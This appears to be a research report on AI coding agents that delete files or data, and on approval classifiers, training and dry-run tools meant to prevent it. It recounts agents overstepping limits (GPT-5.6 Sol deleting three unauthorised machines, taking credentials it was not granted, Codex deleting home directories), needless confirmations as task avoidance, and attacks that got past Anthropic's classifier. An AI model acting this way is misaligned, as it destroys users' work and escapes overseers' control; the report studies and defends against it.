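To find the causes of harm in real use, Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

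The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a flaw without showing any damage. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to develop their categories. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its work and refined the definitions.

Three of the labels bear on approval:

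| Contributing cause | Reports | Share of 290 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules judged a command by its text and missed its effect | 52 | 18% |
| The prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the effect | 31 | 11% |
| The user had let the agent act without asking | 80 | 28% |

The rules in the top row are the harnesses' lists of text patterns for shell commands. Codex's default set has 120 rules in about 4,700 lines of code, and the one in GitHub Copilot for VS Code has 122 in about 5,600. These lists have the weakness that `make clean` illustrates. Many different programs can also have the same effect, so no list of text patterns corresponds exactly to a list of outcomes.

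The other two rows belong to a group of 105 reports in which the user's review contributed to the problem. Since 80 and 31 add up to 111, at least six reports have both labels. Zhong and colleagues think the two labels are connected, because people who keep getting prompts they can't evaluate learn to allow everything. The counts are consistent with this but don't show it, since a user may turn off the prompts just to save time.

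In 83% of the reports that indicate when the user noticed the harm, the user noticed at once. People who could not foresee the effect from the command usually recognised it as soon as they saw the result. However, users who never noticed a loss would rarely have reported one.

These numbers can't be read as rates because nobody knows how many commands ran without trouble over the same two years, and serious losses are probably overrepresented. The survey also has no separate categories for scripts that an agent wrote in one call and ran in another, or for single calls that changed thousands of files. It therefore gives direct evidence that text is a poor guide to effects and that many users stop reviewing, but no direct evidence of how often the other two causes lead to harm.

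### A model in the reviewer's place

Fatigue is the cause that a model can most clearly remove. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode, read-only tools, actions permitted by the user's narrower rules, and edits inside the project run without review, though the user can check the edits later through version control. A classifier reviews everything else, including every other shell command.

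It works in two stages. A fast first pass gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower pass reasons about the same information and makes the final decision. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised:

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed |
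|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower pass cuts false blocks from about 850 in 10,000 calls to about 40, but it misses a higher share of dangerous calls. A false block does little harm in this design because Claude can usually try another approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic also instructs the classifier to judge an action by its real effect, and to judge a script's contents when the agent writes the script and then runs it. The classifier can do this because it receives the agent's earlier tool calls, including the one that wrote the file. A person who glances at `python3 cleanup.py` on the thirty-first prompt of the day is unlikely to scroll back and read the script.

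Auto mode also does not treat a vague request as permission for a bulk operation. In one example from Anthropic's records, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches". Claude listed the remote branches, built a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant only their local branches.

In another case inside Anthropic, Claude tried during a long session to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of containers on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode's classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic doesn't reproduce the commands, so it's unclear whether the classifier's input included the number or only showed that the operation was broad.

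Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and users had chosen their own mode, so differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap. The comparison still agrees with the experiment, and for someone who clicks through prompts without reading them, the classifier is very probably safer than manual approval.

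### What the classifier does not see

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything else, including Claude's explanations and all tool output, so that Claude can't influence the classifier toward a bad decision and instructions hidden in a web page or file can't reach it. Anthropic also tried leaving both the explanations and the output in, and the classifier did worse on overeager actions.

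The classifier does not receive tool output, so it lacks much of the information about the system's state. If Claude reads a Makefile and then proposes `make clean`, the classifier receives the command that opened the file but not the file's contents. If Claude counts the matching rows before deleting them, the classifier receives the counting query and the delete statement but not the resulting count, which could be 4 million.

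Anthropic has since supplied some of the missing state. The classifier now receives the repository's current status before a Git command that could discard uncommitted work. Adding this kind of context was the company's main response when Apollo Research, a UK organisation that tests AI systems for safety, found attacks that got past the classifier. The classifier's miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were artificial and meant to deceive, so they don't measure ordinary mistakes, but the improvement suggests that some misses came from a lack of information.

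The 17% miss rate has another explanation. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission. For example, it took a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the branch's history, which the user had not mentioned. The rate is also uncertain because it represents only about nine of 52 actions, and the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

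Anthropic wrote that the classifier did not check for "consent for the blast radius of the action", meaning how much the action affects. Checking for that consent requires the affected count. When Ana asks an agent to delete her cancelled orders, she has 500 orders in mind. If the filter matches all 10,000, her request still looks like permission to delete orders, and an approver who doesn't know the number can't tell that she didn't agree to delete that many. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that gained more than it lost.

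Blocking every command that looks destructive would not solve the problem either. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers on one team who had turned off approvals and whose machines held credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of their agents ran `DROP TABLE` on production systems. Both were temporary tables that the developer had recently created and meant to rebuild, and no production data was lost.

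Nothing in the setup could distinguish a temporary table from a critical one before the command ran. An approver that refused every `DROP TABLE` would have produced two false blocks, and one that allowed them all would also have allowed the loss of a customer table. The three researchers work for a security company and have not released the underlying records, so the case is weak evidence of how common this is. Similarly, in the comparison of approvers in *Shall We Approve?*, those that relied on text blocked both harmful commands and their harmless counterparts.

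Some teams limit what the classifier has to decide. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, forbid the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes, in their settings. That rule works without an estimate of size, but it also blocks the deletion of a build directory that a compiler could restore in a minute.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Vorwerck reports that Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, leaves auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when a session involves production systems or Terraform. For `terraform destroy`, that check has to include the state file.

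## How well models judge the reach of their own commands

An approver often can't tell what a command will affect, but the model that writes the command can usually find out. It can open the Makefile before it proposes `make clean`, and count the matching rows before it sends a `DELETE`. It also has the output of its earlier tool calls, which Anthropic's classifier does not receive. The model's training largely determines whether it checks first and whether it stops when the result is surprising.

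OpenAI has trained its coding models to avoid destructive actions and has published test results since November 2025. The tests measure whether a model leaves certain things alone, mainly the user's edits, but not whether it can predict how many files or rows a command will change.

### Training a model to leave the user's edits alone

A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) contains a warning that simple instructions such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can hide dangerous operations. OpenAI's examples are `rm -rf` and three Git commands:

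| Command | What it does | What determines how much it affects |
|---|---|---|
| `git clean -xfd` | Deletes all files and folders that Git does not track, including those it has instructions to ignore | What has built up in the project folder |
| `git reset --hard` | Discards all uncommitted changes to tracked files | How much work nobody has committed yet |
| `git push --force` | Replaces a branch on the shared server with the local version | What colleagues have added to that branch |

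None of the three includes a file name. An agent that has just listed the uncommitted changes knows what `git reset --hard` will discard, but it could write the same command without having checked.

OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made during the task. Suppose Ana fixes a price in one file while an agent is rewriting her shop's checkout page. The agent finds a change it did not make, mistakes it for an error, and runs `git reset --hard` to return to a known state. Ana loses the fix and any other uncommitted work in the project.

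OpenAI addressed this with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. During training, a simulated user made edits that conflicted with the coding model's work, and the model earned a reward if it did not revert them. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions.

OpenAI used the same method for its next two coding models. For the second, it also added instructions to the Codex command-line tool so that the model would ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

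The first four scores below come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025). The others come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Higher scores are better.

| Model | Destructive action avoidance |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 |
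| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 |

If the score is the share of test runs in which the model left the user's work intact, failures fell from about one run in three to one in ten. OpenAI deliberately introduces conflicting edits in these runs, so these are not failure rates for ordinary use.

Training may not explain all of the improvement. The largest gain, from 0.76 to 0.88, came with GPT-5.3-Codex, the model for which OpenAI had added the new instructions. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested and deployed earlier models with extra prompts meant to keep them from overwriting things. The later scores in the table probably reflect both the model and its instructions, so a developer who runs the same model in a different harness could get worse results.

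OpenAI trained GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, to avoid overwriting even without the extra prompts. The family's flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored slightly below GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 was tested with those prompts and Sol without them, Sol may have learned more from its training than its score shows.

Small differences in the table mean little. OpenAI describes 0.86 and 0.88 as roughly equal. If each score came from 100 runs, for example, chance could easily explain the gap between 0.86 and 0.90, but almost certainly not the rise from 0.66 to 0.90.

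### Undoing its own changes and no others

Users often ask an agent to undo what it has done. This is harder than leaving a stray edit alone, because the agent has to work out which changes are its own. Suppose an agent has edited 30 files in Ana's project, she has edited 4 others in the meantime, and nobody has committed anything. She asks the agent to undo its work:

| What the agent does | Files reverted | Agent's edits all gone? | Ana's edits kept? |
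|---|---|---|---|
| Runs `git restore .` | 34 | Yes | No |
| Reverts the 30 files it edited | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Reverts 25 of the files it edited | 25 | No | Yes |
| Reverts nothing | 0 | No | Yes |

The shortest command, `git restore .`, restores every changed file in the current directory and below it. Counting the files is a poor check here, because Ana expects about 30 to change back and 34 would not look alarming, but the extra four hold all of her own work. To avoid undoing her work, the agent needs a list of the files it changed itself, and in a long session a script may have changed some of those without naming them.

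Starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI trained its agents to revert their own changes after long sessions while protecting a simulated user's work. It then tested them on difficult examples:

| Model | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on the avoidance test, up from its predecessor's 0.76, but did worse than its predecessor on both of these measures. It had evidently learned not to revert a user's edits during ordinary work without learning to recognise those edits when its task was to revert changes. A good score on one destructive-action test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

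The gains from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5 are also narrower than they look. If a perfect reversion requires the user's work to survive, GPT-5.4 Thinking kept the user's work but failed to undo its own changes properly in about 35% of runs (0.53 − 0.18), compared with about 5% for GPT-5.5. The newer model is much better at undoing its own changes but hardly better at preserving the user's work, which it still failed to do in 43% of runs. The test cases were designed to be hard, but they resemble what happens when a developer keeps working while an agent runs in the same folder.

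### Whether the tests count objects

In OpenAI's description of the training, the reward depends on whether the model reverted the user's changes. In symbols, let U be the set of changes the user made and R the set of changes the agent reverts or deletes. The agent earns the reward if

R ∩ U = ∅

that is, if the two sets have nothing in common. The size of R, which is close to the affected count, does not appear in this condition. An agent that deletes two files and one that deletes 40,000 earn the same reward if neither touches the user's edits. An agent that reverts one of those edits loses as much as an agent that reverts four hundred. OpenAI has not published the exact formula, so the real reward may contain other terms.

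A test with this kind of condition can still catch many large mistakes, because a command that empties a whole project will also hit the user's edits. It is less reliable for moderate ones, as with the protected rows in Kaya and colleagues' database trials. Suppose the user has edited 3 files in a project of 2,000, and a faulty pattern deletes 100 files at random. The chance that it hits at least one of the three is

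1 − (1900/2000 × 1899/1999 × 1898/1998) ≈ 14%

so the test would miss about six in seven such mistakes. If the pattern deleted 1,000 files, the chance would rise to 88%. Real mistakes are not random, since a wrong pattern tends to match files with similar names or in the same folder, but the test still depends on where the protected edits happen to be.

A test can also reward a model for doing too little, since an agent that never deletes anything gets a perfect avoidance score but is useless for clean-up work. OpenAI now also reports a combined measure, in which the model must complete a difficult task without overwriting anything it should have kept. GPT-5.6 Sol matched GPT-5.5 on this measure, and OpenAI's larger models generally did better on complex tasks than the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna.

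A model's sense of scale would be fairly simple to test directly. An evaluator could give the model a command and access to the directory or database, ask how many objects the command would change, and compare the answer with the true number. A rough estimate would be enough. If Ana expects to change 500 cancelled orders and her statement matches 10,000, an estimate of 9,000 still shows that the filter is wrong. OpenAI's destructive-action tests don't include this step, so they can't distinguish a model that misjudged a command's reach from one that judged it correctly and ran the command anyway.

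### GPT-5.6 and actions beyond the request

The most detailed evidence on models that go too far comes from OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on its own employees' coding work. The company took the openings of real sessions, had each model continue from the same point, and used an automated monitor to rate the last turn of each continuation. The shared starting point makes this fairer than comparing sessions from each model's ordinary users, who may set different tasks.

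In the continuations, another model imitated the tools' responses so that a simulated deletion would not delete anything real. This model had the codebase as it stood in the original session, a collection of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to some outside services. The imitation was fairly convincing. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real session out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, and it would have chosen a perfect imitation 50% of the time.

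A convincing simulated response may still misstate how much a command affects. The simulator can use the actual codebase to work out what a wildcard matches, but for a remote database it may have to invent a plausible number of deleted rows, which may be far from the number a live system would return.

The monitor rated misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". OpenAI's examples are deleting data from cloud storage without asking, disabling monitoring systems, disguising actions to get around security controls, and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. Severity 4 applies only when the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI has not seen GPT-5.6 Sol reach that level.

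A severity scale based on the user's likely objection, unlike a simple count, can reflect how hard a loss is to repair. But the size of a deletion affects the rating only if the monitor can determine it. Otherwise, deleting one file from cloud storage without approval and deleting a million could both be rated severity 3.

GPT-5.6 Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 in simulation. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real use of the model inside the company, so the simulation alone is unlikely to explain the result. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low and cautions that the results do not directly measure the risk to customers, because work inside OpenAI differs from work elsewhere.

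OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to models being eager to finish the task and reading instructions loosely, assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. It suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings explains part of the increase. The effect could be stronger when the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) emphasises persistence.

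### Three virtual machines

In one case OpenAI describes, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), which OpenAI calls machines 1, 2 and 3. The model looked for them in one namespace (a named group of resources) and did not find them. Without asking, it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7, killed the processes running there and force-removed worktrees. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might have been lost, and it stopped after the user objected.

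The user had authorised three machines, and the model acted on three others, so checking the number of machines would have missed the mistake. A reviewer could have caught it by comparing the names in the original request with those in the command, without knowing what was on the machines.

The agent at PocketOS also guessed after hitting an obstacle, but it was mistaken about what it was deleting. GPT-5.6 Sol had the authorised names in the conversation and had just failed to find them. More information about the three substitutes might have made it pause, but what it already had was reason enough to ask.

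OpenAI also reports a similar case in which an object-tracking job could not read its files in cloud storage, so GPT-5.6 Sol searched hidden caches for credentials, copied them to the machine running the job, and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running but had not authorised it to find and move credentials. Like the token at PocketOS, credentials taken this way can extend the reach of every later command.

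### What a model's reasoning reveals

A model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out what to do, sometimes shows whether it noticed that it was about to destroy something. OpenAI tests how well a monitor can detect various kinds of behaviour from that text, including coding agents destroying a user's changes while doing a normal task.

The score is the share of destructive runs a monitor flags multiplied by the share of harmless runs it passes, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. A monitor that flags 90% of destructive runs and passes 80% of harmless ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

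GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher than GPT-5.5 on the destructive-action test. OpenAI attributes this to Sol's reasoning, which more often includes explicit plans to delete, revert or modify things already in the workspace. The company says this makes destructive behaviour easier to see and does not necessarily mean it is more common.

In such runs, the model was evidently aware that it was removing something it had not created. Knowing more about the affected files would not have been enough to stop it, but training that penalises the decision might be.

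The $HOME deletions in July 2026 seem to have been a different kind of failure. OpenAI's Sottiaux called them an "honest mistake" in a statement quoted by Willison. If the model believed it was removing a temporary directory, its reasoning would describe a routine clean-up, and a monitor that read only the reasoning would find little to flag. Training a model to respect the user's files also doesn't help much if the model doesn't realise the files are the user's.

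OpenAI finds that, on average across all its tests, monitors that see a model's reasoning do substantially better than monitors that see only its actions. Anthropic, however, found that auto mode's classifier did worse on overeager actions when it also received Claude's explanations and tool output. The findings are hard to compare because OpenAI's average covers many kinds of behaviour, including the handling of health questions, and Anthropic added the explanations and tool output at the same time.

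### The remedies after the July deletions

In July, Sottiaux announced three immediate steps, quoted by Slashdot: OpenAI would update the developer message (standing instructions that the model receives with the user's request), guide more users towards safer permission modes, and add safeguards to the harness. He also promised a detailed post-mortem. Techzine notes that Codex already had an automatic review to block such actions, but it was off in most of these cases.

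Later, second-hand reports give more detail. According to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME`, strengthened the automatic checks on high-risk deletion commands, and added reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour. Renascence, citing the technology site The Decoder, reports that deletion commands now verify their target before they run and that OpenAI removed a way for full-access mode to start unintentionally.

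These measures work at different points:

| Remedy | What it would do about `rm -rf "$HOME"` | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to reuse system variables | Make the model less likely to write the command | Mistakes with any other variable |
| Checking the target before deletion | Refuse the command once the variable turns out to hold the home directory | An acceptable folder with unexpected contents |
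| Safer permission modes | Keep the command inside the project, or have a reviewer block it | Mistakes within the project |
| Further training | Make destructive clean-ups less likely in general | Cases in which the model does not know that a command is destructive |

Checking the target is the most direct of these, because it uses the variable's actual value as well as the command's text. The result comes from the machine rather than the model's judgement, so the check works even when the model confidently misidentifies the target as a temporary directory. But it would not have helped the developer who lost 48,218 files, because the script targeted the right folder and then followed junctions out of it.

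As these reports describe them, none of the measures involves counting files. A target check compares a path with places that a command must not delete, so a folder can pass whether it holds twelve files or half a million. The reports also give no figures for deletions before and after the changes, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

OpenAI had already advised users, in the system card, to supervise GPT-5.6 when it works as a coding agent, particularly over long sessions. That advice is hard to follow when a single deletion finishes in seconds.

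### The cost of asking too often

A model could avoid most accidental deletions by asking the user before every bulk operation. But users want the great majority of these operations to run, and in those cases asking would only slow users down and add to the prompts they already approve without reading.

OpenAI treats needless questions as a fault. When it tested GPT-5.4 Thinking on typical conversations, it included "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviours it tracked, because its earlier research had found this behaviour in GPT-5.1 Thinking. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes the problem as a way of avoiding the task, in which an agent asks for permission even though the request is already clear and no policy requires it to ask.

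Models should therefore ask when a user's edits conflict with the task, but not when the request is clear. For a bulk command, whether to ask can depend on how many records it affects. If Ana asks an agent to archive her cancelled orders and the filter matches 500 of the 10,000 orders in the table, a question is a nuisance, but if it matches all 10,000, a question could keep the agent from archiving the whole table. A model that hasn't checked the count has no good way to tell these cases apart, so it will ask too often, too seldom, or both.

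The right amount of caution also depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose there is a probability p that a command reaches more than the user wants, repairing the damage would take time L, and answering a question takes time c. On average, asking saves time when

p × L > c, or p > c / L

If a question takes Ana two minutes to answer and rebuilding a deleted build directory takes four, the agent should ask only if it thinks the command is more likely than not to be wrong. If restoring the orders table would take ten hours, it should ask whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 1 in 300. These thresholds assume that Ana reads the question properly and would notice the error, so a question that includes the number of orders is more useful than one that only repeats the command.

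OpenAI also tests whether its models ask for confirmation when they should, but only for computer use, in which a model operates programs through the screen. All four models it compared, from GPT-5.2 Thinking to GPT-5.5, scored at least 0.98 on both payments and important messages, and at least 0.91 on confirmations in general.

A payment or an important message is usually recognisable from the action itself. The categories don't include operations that are risky only because they affect many objects, so the high scores are weak evidence about whether a model would stop before deleting 10,000 rows.

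Developers can try to fill the gap themselves. Since GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI has trained its models to follow a confirmation policy written by the developer, in addition to the company's own rules for high-risk actions. A developer could, for instance, tell the model to ask before changing more than 100 records. To follow that rule, the model would have to count the records a command matches before running it.

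A developer tired of needless questions may tell the model to keep going until the work is done, but this also carries a risk. OpenAI sometimes saw more overreach from GPT-5.6 Sol when prompts stressed persistence.

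## Running the command without keeping its effects

To follow a rule such as "ask before changing more than 100 records", an agent needs to know how many records a command will change before the change is permanent. One way to find out is a *dry run*, which reports what a command would change without keeping the changes. Some tools have a preview option. Where a tool has none, an agent can often replace the part of the command that deletes items with one that only lists them. It can also run the real command on a disposable copy of the files, see what changed, and keep or discard the result.

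### Preview options

`git clean -xnd` prints the untracked files and folders that `git clean -xfd` would delete, without deleting anything. The `-n` option does the same for rsync, which copies folders and can also delete destination files that are missing from the source. Many PowerShell commands accept `-WhatIf` for the same purpose. `terraform plan` lists every cloud resource that Terraform would create, change or destroy, and ends with a total for each action.

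Terraform's totals come close to an affected count, but they count resources, so a database counts as one whether it holds ten rows or ten million. Other previews hide the number by shortening the list. If Git tracks nothing in Ana's build directory, the preview lists it on one line, `Would remove build/`, although it holds 3,400 files. PowerShell's preview of a recursive deletion is also one line, naming only the top folder.

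`-WhatIf` works only for commands whose developers built in support for it. Any outside program that a PowerShell script starts will run for real. The script that emptied a Codex user's F: drive passed its deletion from PowerShell to `cmd`, so turning on `-WhatIf` for the whole script would not have saved the files.

A preview also has to follow different code from the real run at some point, since it must skip the deletion. In *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues compared the previews of five tools, including `git clean` and rsync, with real runs whose effects they discarded. They found two differences. One was only in format, but in the other, rsync's preview left out some effects when rsync was run with an option to write a log file.

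Previews in established tools therefore seem fairly dependable. A preview in a script that an agent just wrote deserves less trust, because nobody has checked that the listing code and the deleting code select the same files. The agent that followed junctions into a live project in September had written its own script. A preview that did not enter the junctions would have shown about 7,300 entries, but the deletion would still have removed 55,550 files.

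It can also be hard to tell afterwards whether a run was a dry run or a real one. In 2020 a user complained on rsync's mailing list that they kept mistaking dry runs for real ones because the output looked the same. Korb (2020), in *Question/comment about -n (dry run) flag of rsync*, replied that with the `-v` option the last line ends in "(DRY RUN)". An agent that overlooks that line will report work it has not done.

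### Listing instead of deleting

`find` has no preview option, but its `-print` action can replace `-delete`. `find . -name '*.log' -print` lists the matching files, and adding `| wc -l` counts them. GNU's manual for `find` mentions this kind of test. According to the manual, the two runs can differ because `-delete` makes `find` process a folder's contents before the folder itself, which disables `-prune`, the action that tells `find` to skip a folder.

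`find . -path ./keep -prune -o -name '*.log' -print`

`find . -path ./keep -prune -o -name '*.log' -delete`

The first command lists only the log files outside `keep`, but the second can also delete the ones inside it. Recent GNU versions of `find` stop with an error if given this combination, but not every version has that check. The manual advises adding `-depth` to the test, so that both runs visit files in the same order and the test shows the problem.

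The real run also prints nothing to compare with the rehearsal, because `-delete` turns off the list of files that GNU `find` prints by default. Writing `-delete -print` restores the list, which then contains only the files that `find` deleted.

For other commands, people often put `echo` in front, which prints the command instead of running it. Three of the seven shell users interviewed for *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) said they did this before running something destructive. It catches some of the worst mistakes. For example, `echo rm -rf $OUT/*` prints the command after the shell has expanded it, so if `OUT` is empty, the output lists the machine's top-level folders.

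But `echo` does not list the contents of those folders, and it applies only to the first command on a line. `echo cd build && rm -rf *` prints `cd build` and then deletes everything `*` matches in the current directory.

For Ana's build directory, with 12 entries and 3,400 files, the rehearsals give very different impressions of the same deletion:

| Rehearsal | What it prints |
|---|---|
| `git clean -xnd` | 1 line |
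| `Remove-Item build -Recurse -WhatIf` | 1 line |
| `echo rm -rf build/*` | 1 line with 12 names |
| `find build -type f -print` | 3,400 lines |

None of these helps with `make clean` or `python3 cleanup.py`, where the deletion is in another file. `make -n` prints the commands in a Makefile without running most of them, but if a command starts a script, the preview shows only the script's name.

### Real runs in a disposable layer

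Lamprou and colleagues' answer is `try`, a Linux program that runs any command in an *overlay*, a layer on top of the real files. The command can read the real files through the layer, but its writes go into a separate folder. If it deletes a file, the overlay hides the file from the command by putting a marker in that folder, and the real file stays in place. When the command finishes, `try` lists the changes and lets the user apply all, some or none of them.

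Lamprou and colleagues include an example of a clean-up script with almost the same faulty deletion as Steam's start-up script. When the clean-up script goes wrong under `try`, the user sees a list that begins with `/home (deleted)` and `/etc (deleted)`, and can decline the changes.

This list comes from what the command did, including any script, Makefile or compiled program it started. If the user accepts, `try` applies the recorded changes without running the command again. In the comparison with built-in previews, `try` took 0.26 seconds on average and the previews took 0.03, a difference few people would notice.

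With `try`, a person decides whether to keep the changes. The sandbox described in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) instead uses the command's exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. It copies the project folder before any command that might change it, and restores the copy if the exit code signals an error.

Undoing a failed command's changes is useful when an installation fails halfway. But a script that deletes thousands of the wrong files without an error counts as a success, so the sandbox would keep the result. A separate list of forbidden commands blocks obvious cases such as `rm -rf /`, though it has the usual weaknesses of judging a command by its text. Yan reports that the sandbox adds 14.5% to the running time, but the paper's timings for a test installation, 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 with it, give an increase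 of 39%.

### How Caper decides

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu and colleagues, October 2026) presents Caper, which gives the decision to a separate model. In one example, the command is `make clean && make`, and the project's Makefile deletes `src/` and `.git/`. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. Caper saves a snapshot of the container, then runs the command there with networking off and a time limit, and holds back the output. Meanwhile, a tracing program records the files the command opens, the processes it starts and the connections it attempts.

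The raw trace of a typical command is about 62 KB long, and most of it covers routine steps such as loading libraries. Caper reduces it to a report with a median length of 0.9 KB. Caper finds what the command created, changed or deleted by comparing the project's files before and after, and it includes the altered lines for small text files. The report also covers connection attempts, the command's output, and any reads of files likely to hold passwords or keys. It records the process responsible and, where data might have leaked, the files that process had read beforehand.

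Each Caper report has a target size of under 4 KB and a hard limit of 8 KB. When a report grows too long, Caper first groups by directory the files that the command read, then replaces them with counts, and finally summarises the list of changed files. The report always includes the number of events Caper observed and the number it left out.

The approver is a language model that receives the user's request, the conversation so far, the command and the report. It returns a decision with a short reason. If it allows the command, Caper deletes the snapshot, keeps the container as the command left it, and passes the output to the agent, so the command runs only once. If it blocks the command, Caper discards the container, starts a new one from the snapshot, gives the agent the reason, and tells it to look for a safer way.

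For an allowed command, the snapshot and tracing add about half a second. A blocked command takes about 1.5 seconds because Caper has to rebuild the container. The approver takes about three seconds with or without the report. The average cost of a task rises from 1.7 cents to 1.9 cents.

### What Caper prevented

Wu and colleagues tested Caper and six existing systems on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 shell tasks in which an ordinary development request can lead to a specific harm. YoloFS-Ext, which they built, has 102 tasks in which a tool does what the user asked and also damages another file. Each has a harmless twin with the same request and the same command, so blocking the twin is always a false block. The figures are percentages of tasks:

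| System | SABER: harm | YoloFS-Ext: harm | YoloFS-Ext: completed safely | Twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7 | 71.6 | 17.6 | not applicable |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8 | 62.7 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| YoloFS | 21.2 | 35.3 | 22.5 | not applicable |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0 | 6.9 | 40.2 | 2.0 |
| Caper | 6.7 | 7.8 | 60.8 | 1.0 |

The other four systems, a rule-based checker and three models that judge text, let harm through in 15.0% to 18.8% of SABER tasks and 62.7% to 94.1% of YoloFS-Ext tasks. Caper's lead over all six is too large for chance to explain. Wu and colleagues corrected SABER's scoring rules, which had marked some harmless commands as harmful, but Caper also came first under the original rules, letting harm through in 9.0% of tasks against at least 16.0% for the other systems.

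Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's classifier on GPT-5.6 Luna, the same model that served as Caper's approver, so auto mode's result does not measure Anthropic's product as users get it. Using the same model makes the comparison between the two designs fairer, because mainly the evidence differs.

With Caper, the agent also safely completed fewer SABER tasks (48.6%, compared with 57.4% with no approval), and it declined or paused to ask about more of them (19.1%, up from 9.1%).

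In the detailed SABER results, Caper improved more on information leaks and code tampering than on data and file-system destruction, the harms that matter most for bulk commands. It let through 14.3% of data destruction tasks, compared with 13.0% for auto mode, and 10.6% of file-system destruction tasks, compared with 8.5% for the rule-based checker. Each gap is only one or two tasks, so Caper is probably no worse than those systems at stopping destruction, but there is no sign that it is much better.

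YoloFS-Ext tests whether an approver notices hidden effects, and in every dangerous task the tool deletes or overwrites one protected file. An approver reading the report has to notice that a deployment tool has also altered `src/app.js`, for example, but never that a command has deleted 10,000 files where the user expected 500. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about whether approvers notice when a command affects far more files than expected.

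### Observed and predicted effects

Running the command first is more trouble than asking a model what it would do, so Wu and colleagues tested whether a prediction is good enough. GPT-5.6 Luna read the command and the files it refers to, following references up to three levels deep, and predicted the effects. The approver then received the prediction in place of Caper's report. These are the results for the 102 dangerous tasks and their 102 twins:

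| What the approver had besides the command | Tasks that ended in harm | Twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 18 (17.6%) | 63 (61.8%) |
| The conversation and predicted effects | 4 (3.9%) | 63 (61.8%) |
| The conversation and observed effects | 8 (7.8%) | 1 (1.0%) |

Predictions stopped at least as much harm as observation did, and the difference between four tasks and eight could easily be due to chance. But predictions didn't reduce false blocks. The approver blocked every compiled twin, because the model can't read a compiled program, and about half of the twins with readable code. To approve `make clean`, the approver needs some assurance that the command does nothing else, and a prediction could seldom provide enough.

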